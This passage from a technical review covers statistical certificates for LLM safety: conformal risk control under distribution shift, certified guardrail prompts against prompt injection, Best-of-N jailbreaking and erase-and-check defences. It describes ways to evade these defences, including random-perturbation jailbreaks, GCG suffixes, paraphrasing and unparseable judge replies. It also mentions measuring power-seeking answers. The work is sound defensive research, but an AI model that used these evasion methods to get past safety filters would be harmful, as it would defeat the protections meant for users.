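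They then tried 1,024 simulated settings. Their procedure issued certificates in 583 of them with exact weights, but in only 8 with estimated weights. None of these certificates was false. On real data, where the questions shifted from Wikipedia articles to news stories, it issued none. The procedure must answer a minimum share of questions, which makes this a different task from Prompt Risk Control. The counts therefore don't transfer directly, but they show how many certificates a developer can lose by having to estimate the weights. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026), which provides guarantees that remain valid as the calibration set grows, avoids the problem by assuming the weights under distribution shift are known.

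### How many attacks would break the guarantee?

In practice, a chatbot receives a mixture of ordinary queries and attacks. Suppose that 6% of responses to ordinary queries score above 0.05, and the certificate allows 7.5%. If successful attacks make up a share $s$ of all traffic, the certificate becomes false when

$$0.06\,(1-s)+s>0.075,$$

which happens once $s$ exceeds about 1.6%. On a service that handles a million queries a day, that is about 16,000 successful attacks. One person with a script could send that many, unless the service limits the number of queries per user.

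How much attack traffic the guarantee can tolerate depends on how close the prompt already was to the limit and how often attacks succeed. If 5% of ordinary responses score above 0.05, successful attacks can reach 2.6% of traffic before the guarantee fails, but if 7% do, they can reach only 0.5%. If 6% do, and only one attack in five succeeds while the rest draw harmless refusals, attacks would have to make up about 11% of traffic to break the guarantee.

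An attacker may not need new queries, because reordering familiar ones can break some guarantees. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports tests of several risk-control methods on medical exam questions and school mathematics problems, where a model could answer or abstain. The researchers built 16 adversarial settings by rearranging questions sorted by a calibrated score, and ran each setting ten times. Learn Then Test, the method behind Prompt Risk Control's bound on the mean, exceeded its risk limit in all ten runs of 4 settings. In 10 of the other 12, it never allowed the model to answer. A method designed for such sequences never exceeded the limit, but it refused every question in 9 of the 16 settings. These are question-answering tasks, not chatbot conversations, but they show that the i.i.d. assumption matters even when the questions are familiar.

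### Widening the bound to cover nearby distributions

A developer who can't estimate the new mix of queries could instead use a bound that covers every mix within a set distance of the old one. Statisticians call this approach distributionally robust. It needs no sample of the new traffic, but the developer has to choose the distance, and the bound gets looser as the distance grows.

For VaR the calculation is surprisingly simple. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, showed that the worst value a quantile can take within the stated distance is just a higher quantile of the original scores. One common measure of distance, the χ²-divergence, is half the average squared difference between each importance weight and 1. For a distance of $\rho$, the developer finds the level $\beta$ that satisfies

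$$\beta-\sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}=0.925$$

and bounds the loss at $\beta$ instead of at 92.5%. The election example has a distance of about 0.22, which makes $\beta$ about 99%. To be safe against every shift of that size, including ones that have nothing to do with elections, she can allow only about 1% of ordinary responses to score above 0.05, compared with 7.5% before.

The χ²-divergence becomes infinite as soon as the new traffic contains a type of query that never occurred in the old. *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (2024) states that this family of distances requires the deployment distribution to be absolutely continuous with respect to the calibration distribution, which means that anything impossible in calibration must also be impossible in deployment. The developer can get around this by measuring the distance between the two sets of toxicity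 scores instead of the two sets of queries, as Cauchois and colleagues allow, because responses to ordinary queries sometimes get high scores too. But then she has to guess how toxic the responses to unknown attacks will be.

The Hellinger distance runs from 0 to 1 and stays finite when new kinds of input appear. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, used it to derive bounds for any model with a bounded loss, without looking inside the model. If a share $r$ of ordinary responses exceeds the toxicity limit and a share $s$ of the new traffic consists of queries never seen before, their bound on the share of all responses above the limit simplifies to

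$$r+s(1-2r)+2\sqrt{s(1-s)\,r(1-r)}.$$

The table uses $r=6\%$ and ignores sampling error, which would raise the bound further.

| Unseen attacks as a share of traffic | Share of responses above the limit if every attack succeeds | Bound on that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 10.7% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 15.4% | 29.0% |

The bound is well above the true figure because it also covers every other shift at the same distance, including ones where familiar problem queries become much more common. To certify a limit of 7.5% when only 1% of queries are unseen attacks, the developer would need a prompt with an ordinary rate of about 3.1%, roughly half the 6% in this example.

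This approach can protect the average over all traffic if attacks are rare, but it gives no useful guarantee about the attacks themselves. If none of the attack queries could occur in ordinary traffic, the Hellinger distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum, and the only valid bound on attack success is 100%.

She also has no reliable way to choose the distance. Cauchois and colleagues call this a longstanding problem and offer a heuristic for estimating plausible shifts. Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is still largely unsolved. Both difficulties are worse with an attacker, who can increase the distance by sending more queries. A cautiously large distance may leave nothing to certify. In the 1,024 simulated settings of Liu, Qiao and colleagues, a distributionally robust baseline issued no certificates.

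A developer could also use the idea when choosing a prompt. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) searches for prompts that perform well on the worst distribution within a set distance of the evaluation data, rather than on the evaluation data alone. On one task, automatic debugging, this improved performance under a change of domain by about 25 percentage points, which is a good reason to test prompts on more than one kind of traffic. But the search covers only distributions near the evaluation data, and a good result on debugging doesn't establish that a prompt will resist someone trying to provoke abuse.

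### When a program searches for the queries

All these calculations depend on how often attacks succeed, and a fixed set of red-team queries gives only one estimate of that rate. An attacker can search for queries that succeed more often. In *ToxiPrompt*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared five automated methods for finding queries that draw toxic responses, including one of their own.

They started from the same Anthropic red-team collection. Their method, also called ToxiPrompt, trains a small language model in two stages to write queries. The model first learns to write queries that differ from one another. It then sends queries to a target chatbot and learns to write more queries that produce toxic responses. The target was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. An automatic classifier called Perspective scored the toxicity of several responses to each query, and the researchers kept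 the highest score.

For the same target model, the average of these scores ranged from 0.158 with the weakest search method to 0.651 with ToxiPrompt, about four times as high. A developer who had tested the model only with the weakest method would have greatly underestimated how toxic it could be.

The queries also worked on models that the program had not trained against. Without further training, ToxiPrompt scored 0.595 on a Qwen model and 0.546 on a Mistral model. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare on a small open model before trying the real target, although the study tested only small targets, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

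Lee and Lee also scored the responses with Detoxify, which gave ToxiPrompt 0.814. This isn't comparable to the median of 0.00083 that Zollo and colleagues measured on red-team queries, because the models are different and Lee and Lee's figure takes the worst of several responses, while the median is over single responses. Taking the worst of several raises the score a lot by itself. If each response had a 10% chance of being toxic, the worst of four would be toxic about 34% of the time.

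In the closest test to a direct comparison, Lee and Lee removed the training and sampled queries from the original model. Toxicity was then very low, which suggests that the search, and not just the hostile subject matter, caused much of the effect. But a language model wrote these queries too, so the test isn't a clean comparison with human red-team queries.

Some of the high scores may overstate the harm. The most successful queries included long runs of obscenities in several languages, and some responses scored highly mainly because the chatbot repeated the obscenities. Three people who rated a selection of each method's most harmful responses also judged ToxiPrompt's to be the worst, with an average harmfulness of 0.85 against 0.52 for the next method, though they agreed with one another only moderately.

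Lee and Lee found that searching can uncover far more toxicity than sampling does. They disabled system prompts throughout, so their results don't show how much of that toxicity a well-chosen system prompt would have prevented.

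## A certified guardrail prompt under repeated attack

A low toxicity score doesn't rule out a successful attack, so Jawad and colleagues certified a measure closer to what a defender cares about, the share of attacks that get past a guardrail. Their guardrail is a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, which reads a piece of text and answers BLOCK or ALLOW. Its instructions on what to block come only from its system prompt. Like the chatbot's developer, they have to pick one system prompt from many, but their validation set contains attacks, and the loss counts the ones the judge misses.

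Each malicious item gets a loss of 1 if the judge allows it and 0 if not, so the mean loss is the missed-attack rate. Jawad and colleagues look for the prompt with the highest benign pass rate among those with a certified missed-attack rate of at most $\alpha$.

### Certifying a fixed pool of prompts

The simpler procedure, CPS (certified prompt search), first splits the data at random, with a fifth for writing prompts, three fifths for certification and a fifth for a final test. Most of the experiments used two public datasets, BIPIA and Deepset. BIPIA contains documents, some with a hidden instruction, and its certification set had 903 malicious and 897 harmless items. Deepset is a smaller collection of direct injections, jailbreaks and ordinary requests, and its certification set had 149 malicious and 248 harmless items.

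CPS draws 20 random samples from the training data and runs GEPA, an automatic prompt optimizer, on each. This produces 20 candidate prompts before anyone looks at the certification data, so Learn Then Test applies. The developer then counts the attacks that each candidate misses and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound. Jawad and colleagues set $\delta=0.10$, so with 20 candidates each bound may fail with probability 0.5%. CPS picks the prompt with the highest benign pass rate on the certification data among those with a bound no higher than $\alpha$.

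The following limits come from applying the Clopper–Pearson formula to these sample sizes.

| Target missed-attack rate | Most misses allowed on BIPIA (903 attacks) | Most misses allowed on Deepset (149 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67 (7.4%) | 5 (3.4%) |
| 20% | 149 (16.5%) | 17 (11.4%) |
| 30% | 235 (26.0%) | 30 (20.1%) |

Certification is much harder on Deepset, the smaller dataset. With a single candidate and a target of 10%, the limits would be 78 on BIPIA and 9 on Deepset. Testing 20 candidates lowers the limit by about a seventh on BIPIA and almost half on Deepset.

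CPS also guarantees that the chosen prompt's benign pass rate is close to the best among the certified prompts, but this guarantee is loose. At a 90% confidence level, the chosen prompt's rate could still be up to about 12 percentage points below the best on BIPIA and 22 on Deepset.

### Rewriting prompts without spoiling the holdout

If none of the 20 prompts is good enough, CPS returns nothing. If a developer then looks at the failures, rewrites the prompt and tests it again on the same data, the certificate is no longer valid. The developer could add a rule against each missed attack and bring the missed-attack rate on those examples down to zero without blocking any new attacks.

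*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) traces the general problem to a simulation by the statistician David Freedman. He picked the variables that seemed most closely related to an outcome, then tested them on the same data. The tests showed significant relationships even when none existed.

Using fresh examples for every new prompt is safe but requires many examples. With 903 attacks and 20 prompts, each prompt would get 45. Even if a prompt missed none of its 45, the developer could certify only that its missed-attack rate is at most about 11%, which is above a 10% target.

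Dwork and colleagues proposed reusing one holdout (a set of examples kept apart from training) while limiting what the analyst learns from it. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea into a procedure called Guess and Check, because the earlier bounds often did no better in practice than splitting the data. CRISP, the second procedure from Jawad and colleagues, adapts Guess and Check to prompts.

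In each of 20 rounds, CRISP uses a language model to rewrite up to two prompts. One rewrite is meant to make a certified prompt block fewer harmless items, and the other is meant to make an uncertified prompt catch more attacks. CRISP gives the model a few examples of each prompt's errors, all from the training data.

CRISP then computes an upper bound on the new prompt's missed-attack rate from the training attacks. If this bound is above $\alpha$, CRISP rejects the prompt without using the certification attacks. Otherwise, it computes the same kind of bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is higher, CRISP issues it as the certificate and returns only a pass result to the search.

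If the training bound is not the higher of the two, the prompt has probably overfitted to the training examples. In that case, CRISP releases a rounded figure from the holdout and makes later checks stricter to account for the information this reveals. The search ends when the holdout can no longer provide a valid figure.

The guarantee survives because the search learns so little. Once the training data and the rewriter's random choices are fixed, each new prompt depends only on the outcomes of earlier checks. In principle, the developer could write out every prompt that any sequence of outcomes would lead to before she touched the holdout. She can then treat all of these prompts as candidates and divide $\delta$ among them. Twenty pass-or-fail checks have over a million possible sequences of outcomes, but all 20 pass in only one of them and exactly one fails in only 20. CRISP uses this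 to give likely sequences a larger share of $\delta$. The failure probability allowed at each check is

$$\beta=\frac{\delta\,c_i\,c_f}{\nu},\qquad c_j=\frac{6}{\pi^2(j+1)^2},$$

where $i$ is the number of earlier checks, $f$ is the number that failed and $\nu$ is a count of the histories with that many failures, including the rounded figures that CRISP could have released. The weights $c_j$ add up to 1, which keeps the total over all histories to at most $\delta$.

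With $\delta=0.10$, the first check may fail with a probability of 3.7%. If every check passes, the twentieth may fail with a probability of 0.009%, far below the 0.5% that CPS allows each of its 20 candidates.

The training bound has to meet the same standard with fewer examples. For a target of 10% on BIPIA, the first prompt may miss at most 20 of the 301 training attacks, and the twentieth may miss at most 12. Deepset has 58 training attacks, so after four checks CRISP would reject even a prompt that missed none of them. A developer using adaptive search therefore gets at most four useful checks on Deepset, however many rounds they run.

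### Results on held-out data

Jawad and colleagues used two OpenAI models as judges. Each cell gives the missed-attack rate followed by the benign pass rate on the test data. The unoptimised prompt is the short instruction that every search started from.

| Judge and target | Method | BIPIA | Deepset |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, no target | Unoptimised | 60% / 90% | 29% / 92% |
| gpt-4o-mini, 10% | CPS | 6% / 84% | none certified |
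| gpt-4o-mini, 10% | CRISP | 2% / 58% | 2% / 83% |
| gpt-4o-mini, 20% | CPS | 12% / 86% | 5% / 97% |
| gpt-4o-mini, 20% | CRISP | 11% / 86% | 13% / 95% |
| gpt-4o-mini, 30% | CPS | 25% / 88% | 16% / 96% |
| gpt-4o-mini, 30% | CRISP | 20% / 86% | 11% / 96% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, no target | Unoptimised | 38% / 93% | 35% / 97% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 10% | CPS | none certified | none certified |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 10% | CRISP | 1% / 78% | 4% / 94% |
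| gpt-5.4-mini, 20% | CPS | none certified | 9% / 99% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 20% | CRISP | 14% / 85% | 5% / 99% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 30% | CPS | 17% / 86% | 15% / 100% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 30% | CRISP | 18% / 89% | 9% / 100% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its target. The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. With gpt-4o-mini on BIPIA, the CPS prompt for a 20% target cut the missed-attack rate from 60% to 12%, while the benign pass rate fell by only four percentage points. Choosing a system prompt by testing it on a sample of attacks can therefore help against new attacks from the same source.

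CPS certified no prompt in 4 of the 12 settings. Two of these were on Deepset with a 10% target, where a prompt could miss at most 5 of 149 attacks and still be certified. The other two were on BIPIA with gpt-5.4-mini, where the sample was large enough. The 20% target there allowed a prompt to miss up to 149 of 903 attacks, but all 20 candidates missed more.

CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings, though not always a better one. With gpt-4o-mini on BIPIA and a target of 10%, its prompt blocked 42% of harmless documents, compared with 16% for the CPS prompt. This is probably partly because the strict test on the training data favours prompts that miss far fewer attacks than the target allows.

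A single split can't show how often the guarantee holds, so Jawad and colleagues ran CRISP on 50 fresh splits of BIPIA with gpt-4o-mini. For the 20% target, CRISP certified a prompt on 49 splits, and all 49 stayed within the target on test data. For the 30% target, all 50 did. The average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, about half the targets. The splits all came from the same pool of about 3,000 documents, so the results aren't independent. Jawad and colleagues did not test the 10% target this way.

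They also tested each prompt only on the dataset that produced it. A prompt certified on BIPIA's hidden instructions might do much worse on Deepset's direct attacks, or the reverse. The nearest evidence is from Prompt Guard, a Meta classifier they included for comparison, which let through 78% of harmless items on BIPIA but 14% on Deepset. This shows that a guardrail's error rates can change a great deal between datasets, but the result may not apply to a prompted judge because Prompt Guard is a trained classifier.

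### One try or a hundred

All of these figures give the attacker one try per attack. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, 100 tries succeed with probability

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\%.$$

But if 2% of attacks always get through and the rest never do, the share that get through within 100 tries is still 2%. A certificate for the missed-attack rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, because both have the same rate on the first try.

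Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each harmful request has its own success rate, and that these rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. The expected share of requests that still haven't succeeded after $N$ tries is then

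$$\frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+N)},$$

which shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-a}$ when $N$ is large. The average success rate on the first try is 2% in every row below.

| How success rates vary between attacks | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Moderate variation ($a=1$, $b=49$) | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| Strong variation ($a=0.1$, $b=4.9$) | 2% | 11% | 27% |
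| 2% always succeed, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A defender is therefore better off if the attacks that get through are always the same few, because she can add rules against them. If every attack has a small chance of success, an attacker can exploit that by trying repeatedly.

Feng and colleagues tested their prediction model on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two target models and two automatic graders. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method reuses each request's observed success rate, so it treats a request that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed. Its error was 12.04 points.

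They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse on the first try than a model trained to write attacks, but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%. The ranking of defences could change in the same way, so the prompt with the lowest missed-attack rate on one try may not be the best after 100 tries.

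### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, showed that simple persistence can jailbreak a model. Their program makes random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambled letters and odd capitalisation, and sends new versions until one gets a harmful answer or it has used all $N$ tries. It doesn't use failed attempts to choose later ones, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

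Plain requests sent once to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. The program succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on about 50% within 100 tries, which cost $9 for all 159 requests. These models date from 2024, so the figures don't show how vulnerable a 2026 model would be.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate roughly followed a power law,

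$$-\ln(\text{success rate})=cN^{-d},$$

with $c$ and $d$ fitted separately for each model. A curve through the two Claude figures has $d\approx0.28$ and would put the success rate at about 62% after 1,000 tries and 88% after 100,000. When Hughes and colleagues fitted such curves to the first 1,000 tries on text, they predicted success after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why results over repeated attempts follow a power law, a pattern that also appears when models try to solve mathematical problems. If a request has a fixed success rate, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaging over requests with very different success rates can produce something close to a power law, because once the easy requests have succeeded, the remaining failures are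 mostly on hard ones.

Researchers disagree about how exact the law is. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a power law for attacks that push the model weakly towards unsafe answers and an exponential law for strong ones. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success doesn't follow a clean power law, and that the apparent change to an exponential could come from the datasets' limited size. Experiments give some support for predicting success at ten times as many tries, but extrapolating much further is risky.

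Best-of-N succeeds partly because of randomness in the model's answers. When Hughes and colleagues took altered texts that had worked and sent them again, the texts worked only about 30% of the time. Jawad and colleagues run their judge at temperature zero, which removes most of this randomness, so an attacker gains little by sending the same text twice but can still change the text. Hughes and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero lowered the attack's success rate on text by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model, and that the attack still worked on every model.

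Random changes are also a weak attack. When Hughes and colleagues placed many examples of harmful compliance before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of tries needed to reach 74% success fell from about 6,000 to 274.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

A developer may see no failures in a small test and still face some in deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these failures from a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it draws the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be small but measurable even if the query never draws the behaviour in ordinary tests.

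Jones and colleagues look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. If $p$ is the probability that the top 1 in $n$ queries reach, their method assumes that $-\ln p$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose $p$ is one in a million for the top 1 in 100 queries and one in ten thousand for the top 1 in 1,000. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling at that rate, $p$ will be about 0.2% for the top 1 in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top 1 in 100,000. They estimate the rate by fitting a line to the ten highest values in the test.

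The method used 900 queries to forecast the worst query's probability among 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But across the main tests of this kind, it erred on the unsafe side by underestimating that probability 34% of the time.

They also applied the method to system prompts. They generated 100,000 for assistants with different jobs and personalities, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose answers such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions. For individual questions, their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer under any prompt were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the test sample had pushed the probability above 0.5. A set of harmless-looking system prompts can therefore contain rare bad ones that a small test won't reveal.

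Forecasts like these extend a test only to more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they studied attackers who don't adapt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a more efficient way to estimate the probabilities themselves, and also notes that the forecasts need access to the distribution of inputs after deployment.

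The method doesn't apply directly to the guardrail because, at temperature zero, the judge either blocks a given text or allows it, so there are almost no small probabilities to extrapolate from. The developer could instead make many random variants of each attack and count how many get through, which would give her the kind of data that Feng and colleagues use.

### How the certified prompt held up

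Jawad and colleagues ran a Best-of-N test on BIPIA with gpt-4o-mini as the judge. They took 30 attacks from the test data and prepared a bank of variants for each by randomly changing characters, adding harmless padding, softening the phrasing and moving the hidden instruction elsewhere in the document. An attack succeeded if the judge allowed at least one of its first $N$ variants.

The CRISP prompt for the 10% target stayed at or below 7% through 100 tries. The prompt from MIPROv2, an optimiser that maximises average accuracy, reached 80% by 40 tries, and GEPA's prompt reached 80% by 100.

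This result is encouraging for CRISP because its prompt seems to have blocked most attacks in every form the researchers tried. On the full test set, the prompt missed 2% of attacks on a single try. If every variant had had an independent 2% chance of succeeding, about 26 of the 30 attacks would have succeeded within 100 tries, but at most two did.

Thirty attacks are too few for a precise estimate. With two successes in 30, the true rate could be almost 20% at 95% confidence, so the test doesn't establish that the rate after 100 tries is below 10%. It does show a real difference from MIPROv2, because a gap of 24 successes to 2 is far too large to be luck.

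It is less clear that certification caused the difference. The CRISP prompt let through only 58% of harmless documents in the main test, compared with 88% for MIPROv2's and 90% for GEPA's. A prompt that blocks nearly half of harmless documents will also tend to block disguised attacks. The other two prompts already missed about a third or more of attacks on a single try. Comparing prompts that let through similar shares of harmless documents would help separate the effect of certification from that of strictness, but Jawad and colleagues don't discuss such a comparison.

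The variants were also the same for every prompt, and nobody revised them after seeing what a particular prompt blocked, so the test was a large static attack. An adaptive attacker might even target the judge, for example by causing it to give a reply the program can't parse, which the program treats as ALLOW.

The test may overstate the danger in one respect. Jawad and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the judge allowed it, without checking whether the altered text would still work on the model behind the guardrail. Some of the heavily disguised variants might have got past the judge but had no effect on that model.

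Jawad and colleagues describe the test as a diagnostic and say that the certificate does not cover repeated queries or adaptive attackers. They add that changing the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate the certificate, and recommend using a certified prompt as one of several layers of defence. This is because, as with toxicity, two judges can agree on every certification example and still differ on a text that only an attacker would send.

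A developer could extend the certificate to some repeated attacks by generating 100 random variants of each of the 903 certification attacks and counting an attack as missed if the judge allowed any variant. The same Clopper–Pearson bound would apply, so with 20 candidates and a target of 10%, a prompt could again miss at most 67 attacks to be certified. Testing each prompt would take 90,300 calls to the judge. The certificate would cover an attacker who draws 100 variants from the same generator, but not one who writes his own.

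## Guarantees written for a named family of attacks

A developer can't sample an attacker's queries in advance, but she can write a program that generates attack texts and sample from its output. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this approach to certify language models against randomly generated prefixes. Other researchers have tried to provide guarantees that hold for every attack of a certain form.

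### Randomly drawn prefixes

Chaudhary and colleagues measured counterfactual bias, a difference between a model's answers to prompts that differ only in the group of people they mention. For example, the model might complete the same sentence about a profession, once for a man and once for a woman. A program adds one randomly drawn prefix to the start of both prompts, and an automatic detector labels the pair of answers as biased or unbiased.

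The simplest generator strings together 100 random tokens. Another takes a popular hand-written jailbreak, inserts instructions from a second jailbreak at random, and replaces about 1% of the tokens. A third adds random noise to the numbers that represent the jailbreak inside the model, which is possible only with open models.

For each pair of prompts, they drew 50 prefixes and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an unbiased pair of answers. If all 50 pairs of answers are unbiased, the lower bound is about 93%, and no model can score above that. The table gives the bounds for gender bias, averaged over 250 pairs of prompts.

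| Model | Unbiased with the original jailbreak | Average bounds with random mixtures of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41% | 22% to 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% | 44% to 67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 74.1% | 60% to 83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.9% | 80% to 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 92% to 100% |

These are old models, but the GPT-4 result shows that testing a single attack text can be misleading. The original jailbreak almost never produced a biased answer, but random variations on it sometimes did. Variation can also weaken an attack. On a second dataset, about racial stereotypes, Mistral's answers were unbiased 73% of the time with the original jailbreak, while the bounds for the mixtures were 85% to 99%. Strings of random tokens had little effect on most models.

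The true rates of bias are probably higher than these figures. When Chaudhary and colleagues compared their gender-bias detector with human judgements, 93% of the pairs it flagged were biased, but it found only half of the biased pairs. With those error rates, a model that the detector flags 10% of the time would be biased about 19% of the time.

The developer draws the prefixes herself, so the i.i.d. assumption holds by construction. But like a certificate for ordinary traffic, this one covers only random draws. Suppose 1% of the prefixes the generator can produce always work. Fifty draws would miss all of them about 60% of the time. The developer would then get the best possible certificate, but an attacker could still search for a prefix that works.

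The random-token generator can produce every possible 100-token jailbreak, but each is far too rare to affect the certificate. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore describe their guarantees as covering average-case behaviour. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, reuses their jailbreak mixtures and also certifies from random samples.

### Erasing the attacker's text

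Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, gave a guarantee for every attack of a certain form. In these attacks, the attacker appends a string of tokens to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. Programs such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) find these strings by using a model's gradients to choose which tokens to change, and the strings often look like gibberish.

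The erase-and-check defence runs the filter on the whole input, then removes up to $d$ tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. It blocks the input if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose the filter catches 90 out of 100 plain harmful requests, and $d$ is 20. An attacker adds seven tokens to each request. When the procedure has removed seven tokens, what remains is the original request, and the filter flags it in 90 cases. The same is true for any other suffix of up to 20 tokens, so the procedure catches at least 90 of the 100 attacks. In general, for a harmful request $x$ and a suffix $s$,

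$$\mathbb{E}_x[\text{erase-and-check flags } x+s]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_x[\text{filter flags } x]\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ of at most } d \text{ tokens}.$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and 21 runs of the filter cover them all. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker found the suffix, so it holds even against an adaptive attacker who knows how the defence works. The developer can compute it without any examples of attacks, because she only has to measure the filter on requests without a suffix.

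Kumar and colleagues built one filter by giving Llama 2 a system prompt that told it to classify requests, and another by training DistilBERT, a small language model, as a classifier. The Llama 2 filter caught 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public collection, and the DistilBERT filter caught all 120 that they kept for testing. Those rates, 92% and 100%, are also the certified rates for erase-and-check. But a test on 120 requests lets the developer claim, with 95% confidence, only that the DistilBERT filter catches at least 97.5% of requests from the same source.

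The guarantee therefore holds for the worst-case suffix, but only on average across requests. In the 90% example, the procedure may block some of the other ten requests because the filter flags a shortened version, but it isn't guaranteed to. An attacker who finds one that gets through can keep sending it without a suffix.

### What the extra checks cost

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the extra text. Harmful requests in AdvBench average 16 tokens, so an attack that adds 20 tokens produces an input of 36. To cover up to 20 added tokens, the procedure has to check this many versions of it:

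| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 55 billion |

Protecting against more than a few scattered tokens is therefore impractical. With DistilBERT as the filter, protecting against six took 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single block of up to 30 tokens.

Every extra check is another chance to block a harmless request. If each check independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would block about 2% of harmless requests and 531 would block about 41%. Checks on similar texts aren't independent, so the real increase is smaller. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, Kumar and colleagues measured benign pass rates of 97% with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. When they allowed an unbroken run of adversarial tokens anywhere in the prompt, Llama 2's pass rate fell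 faster, and they could extend the protection to only 12 tokens before the rate got much worse. DistilBERT did better, partly because they had trained it on shortened versions of harmless requests.

Real users' requests might trigger more false alarms than the harmless test requests, which ChatGPT wrote on subjects like Marie Curie and supply and demand. Shortening a harmless question can make it look dangerous, as when "How do I kill a frozen program?" becomes "How do I kill a".

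Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions that give up the guarantee. One, which runs the filter on a random 30% of the shortened texts, still caught over 90% of attacks with 20-token suffixes. If the filter had flagged only the exact original request, this version would have caught about 30%, so the filter must also have flagged other shortened texts. However, the researchers used GCG to find suffixes that fooled the filter alone. An attacker who optimised against the filter and erasing together might do better.

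### Paraphrases and longer attacks

The guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker adds more than $d$ tokens. With $d=20$ and a 21-token suffix, the procedure never checks the original request on its own. It might still block the attack, but there is no lower bound on how often. Without erasing, 12 tokens generated by GCG were enough to reduce the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero. Most chatbots accept inputs of thousands of tokens, so an attacker can add more than 20.

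The guarantee also depends on where the jailbreak is placed. If the procedure removes tokens only from the end, the guarantee does not cover a jailbreak placed before the request, however short it is.

Paraphrasing also avoids the guarantee, because deleting parts of a rewritten request cannot recover the original wording. The procedure is then certain to catch the attack only if the filter recognises the paraphrase itself. The same applies to the scrambled letters in Best-of-N jailbreaking, which change the request instead of adding to it. Kumar and colleagues leave guarantees against such changes to future work.

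### Smoothing

*SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a defence based on the idea that attack strings are fragile. It makes several copies of a query, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. The attack succeeds only if it works on more than half of the copies. If $p$ is the probability that it fails on one copy, the probability that it fails against $N$ copies is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,p^{\,t}(1-p)^{N-t}.$$

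With ten copies and $p=0.8$, the defence stops the attack 99.4% of the time. But if $p$ is 0.2, it stops the attack only about 3% of the time, so voting makes a robust attack more likely to succeed than using a single altered copy would.

The certificate therefore depends on $p$, which the developer doesn't know for an attack she hasn't seen. The proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calculates $p$ by assuming that an attack fails exactly when the random changes alter at least $k$ characters of its suffix. Erase-and-check requires only a limit on the attack's length, which anyone can check by counting the tokens in the suffix. The developer can't tell from that length how many characters must change before a new attack fails.

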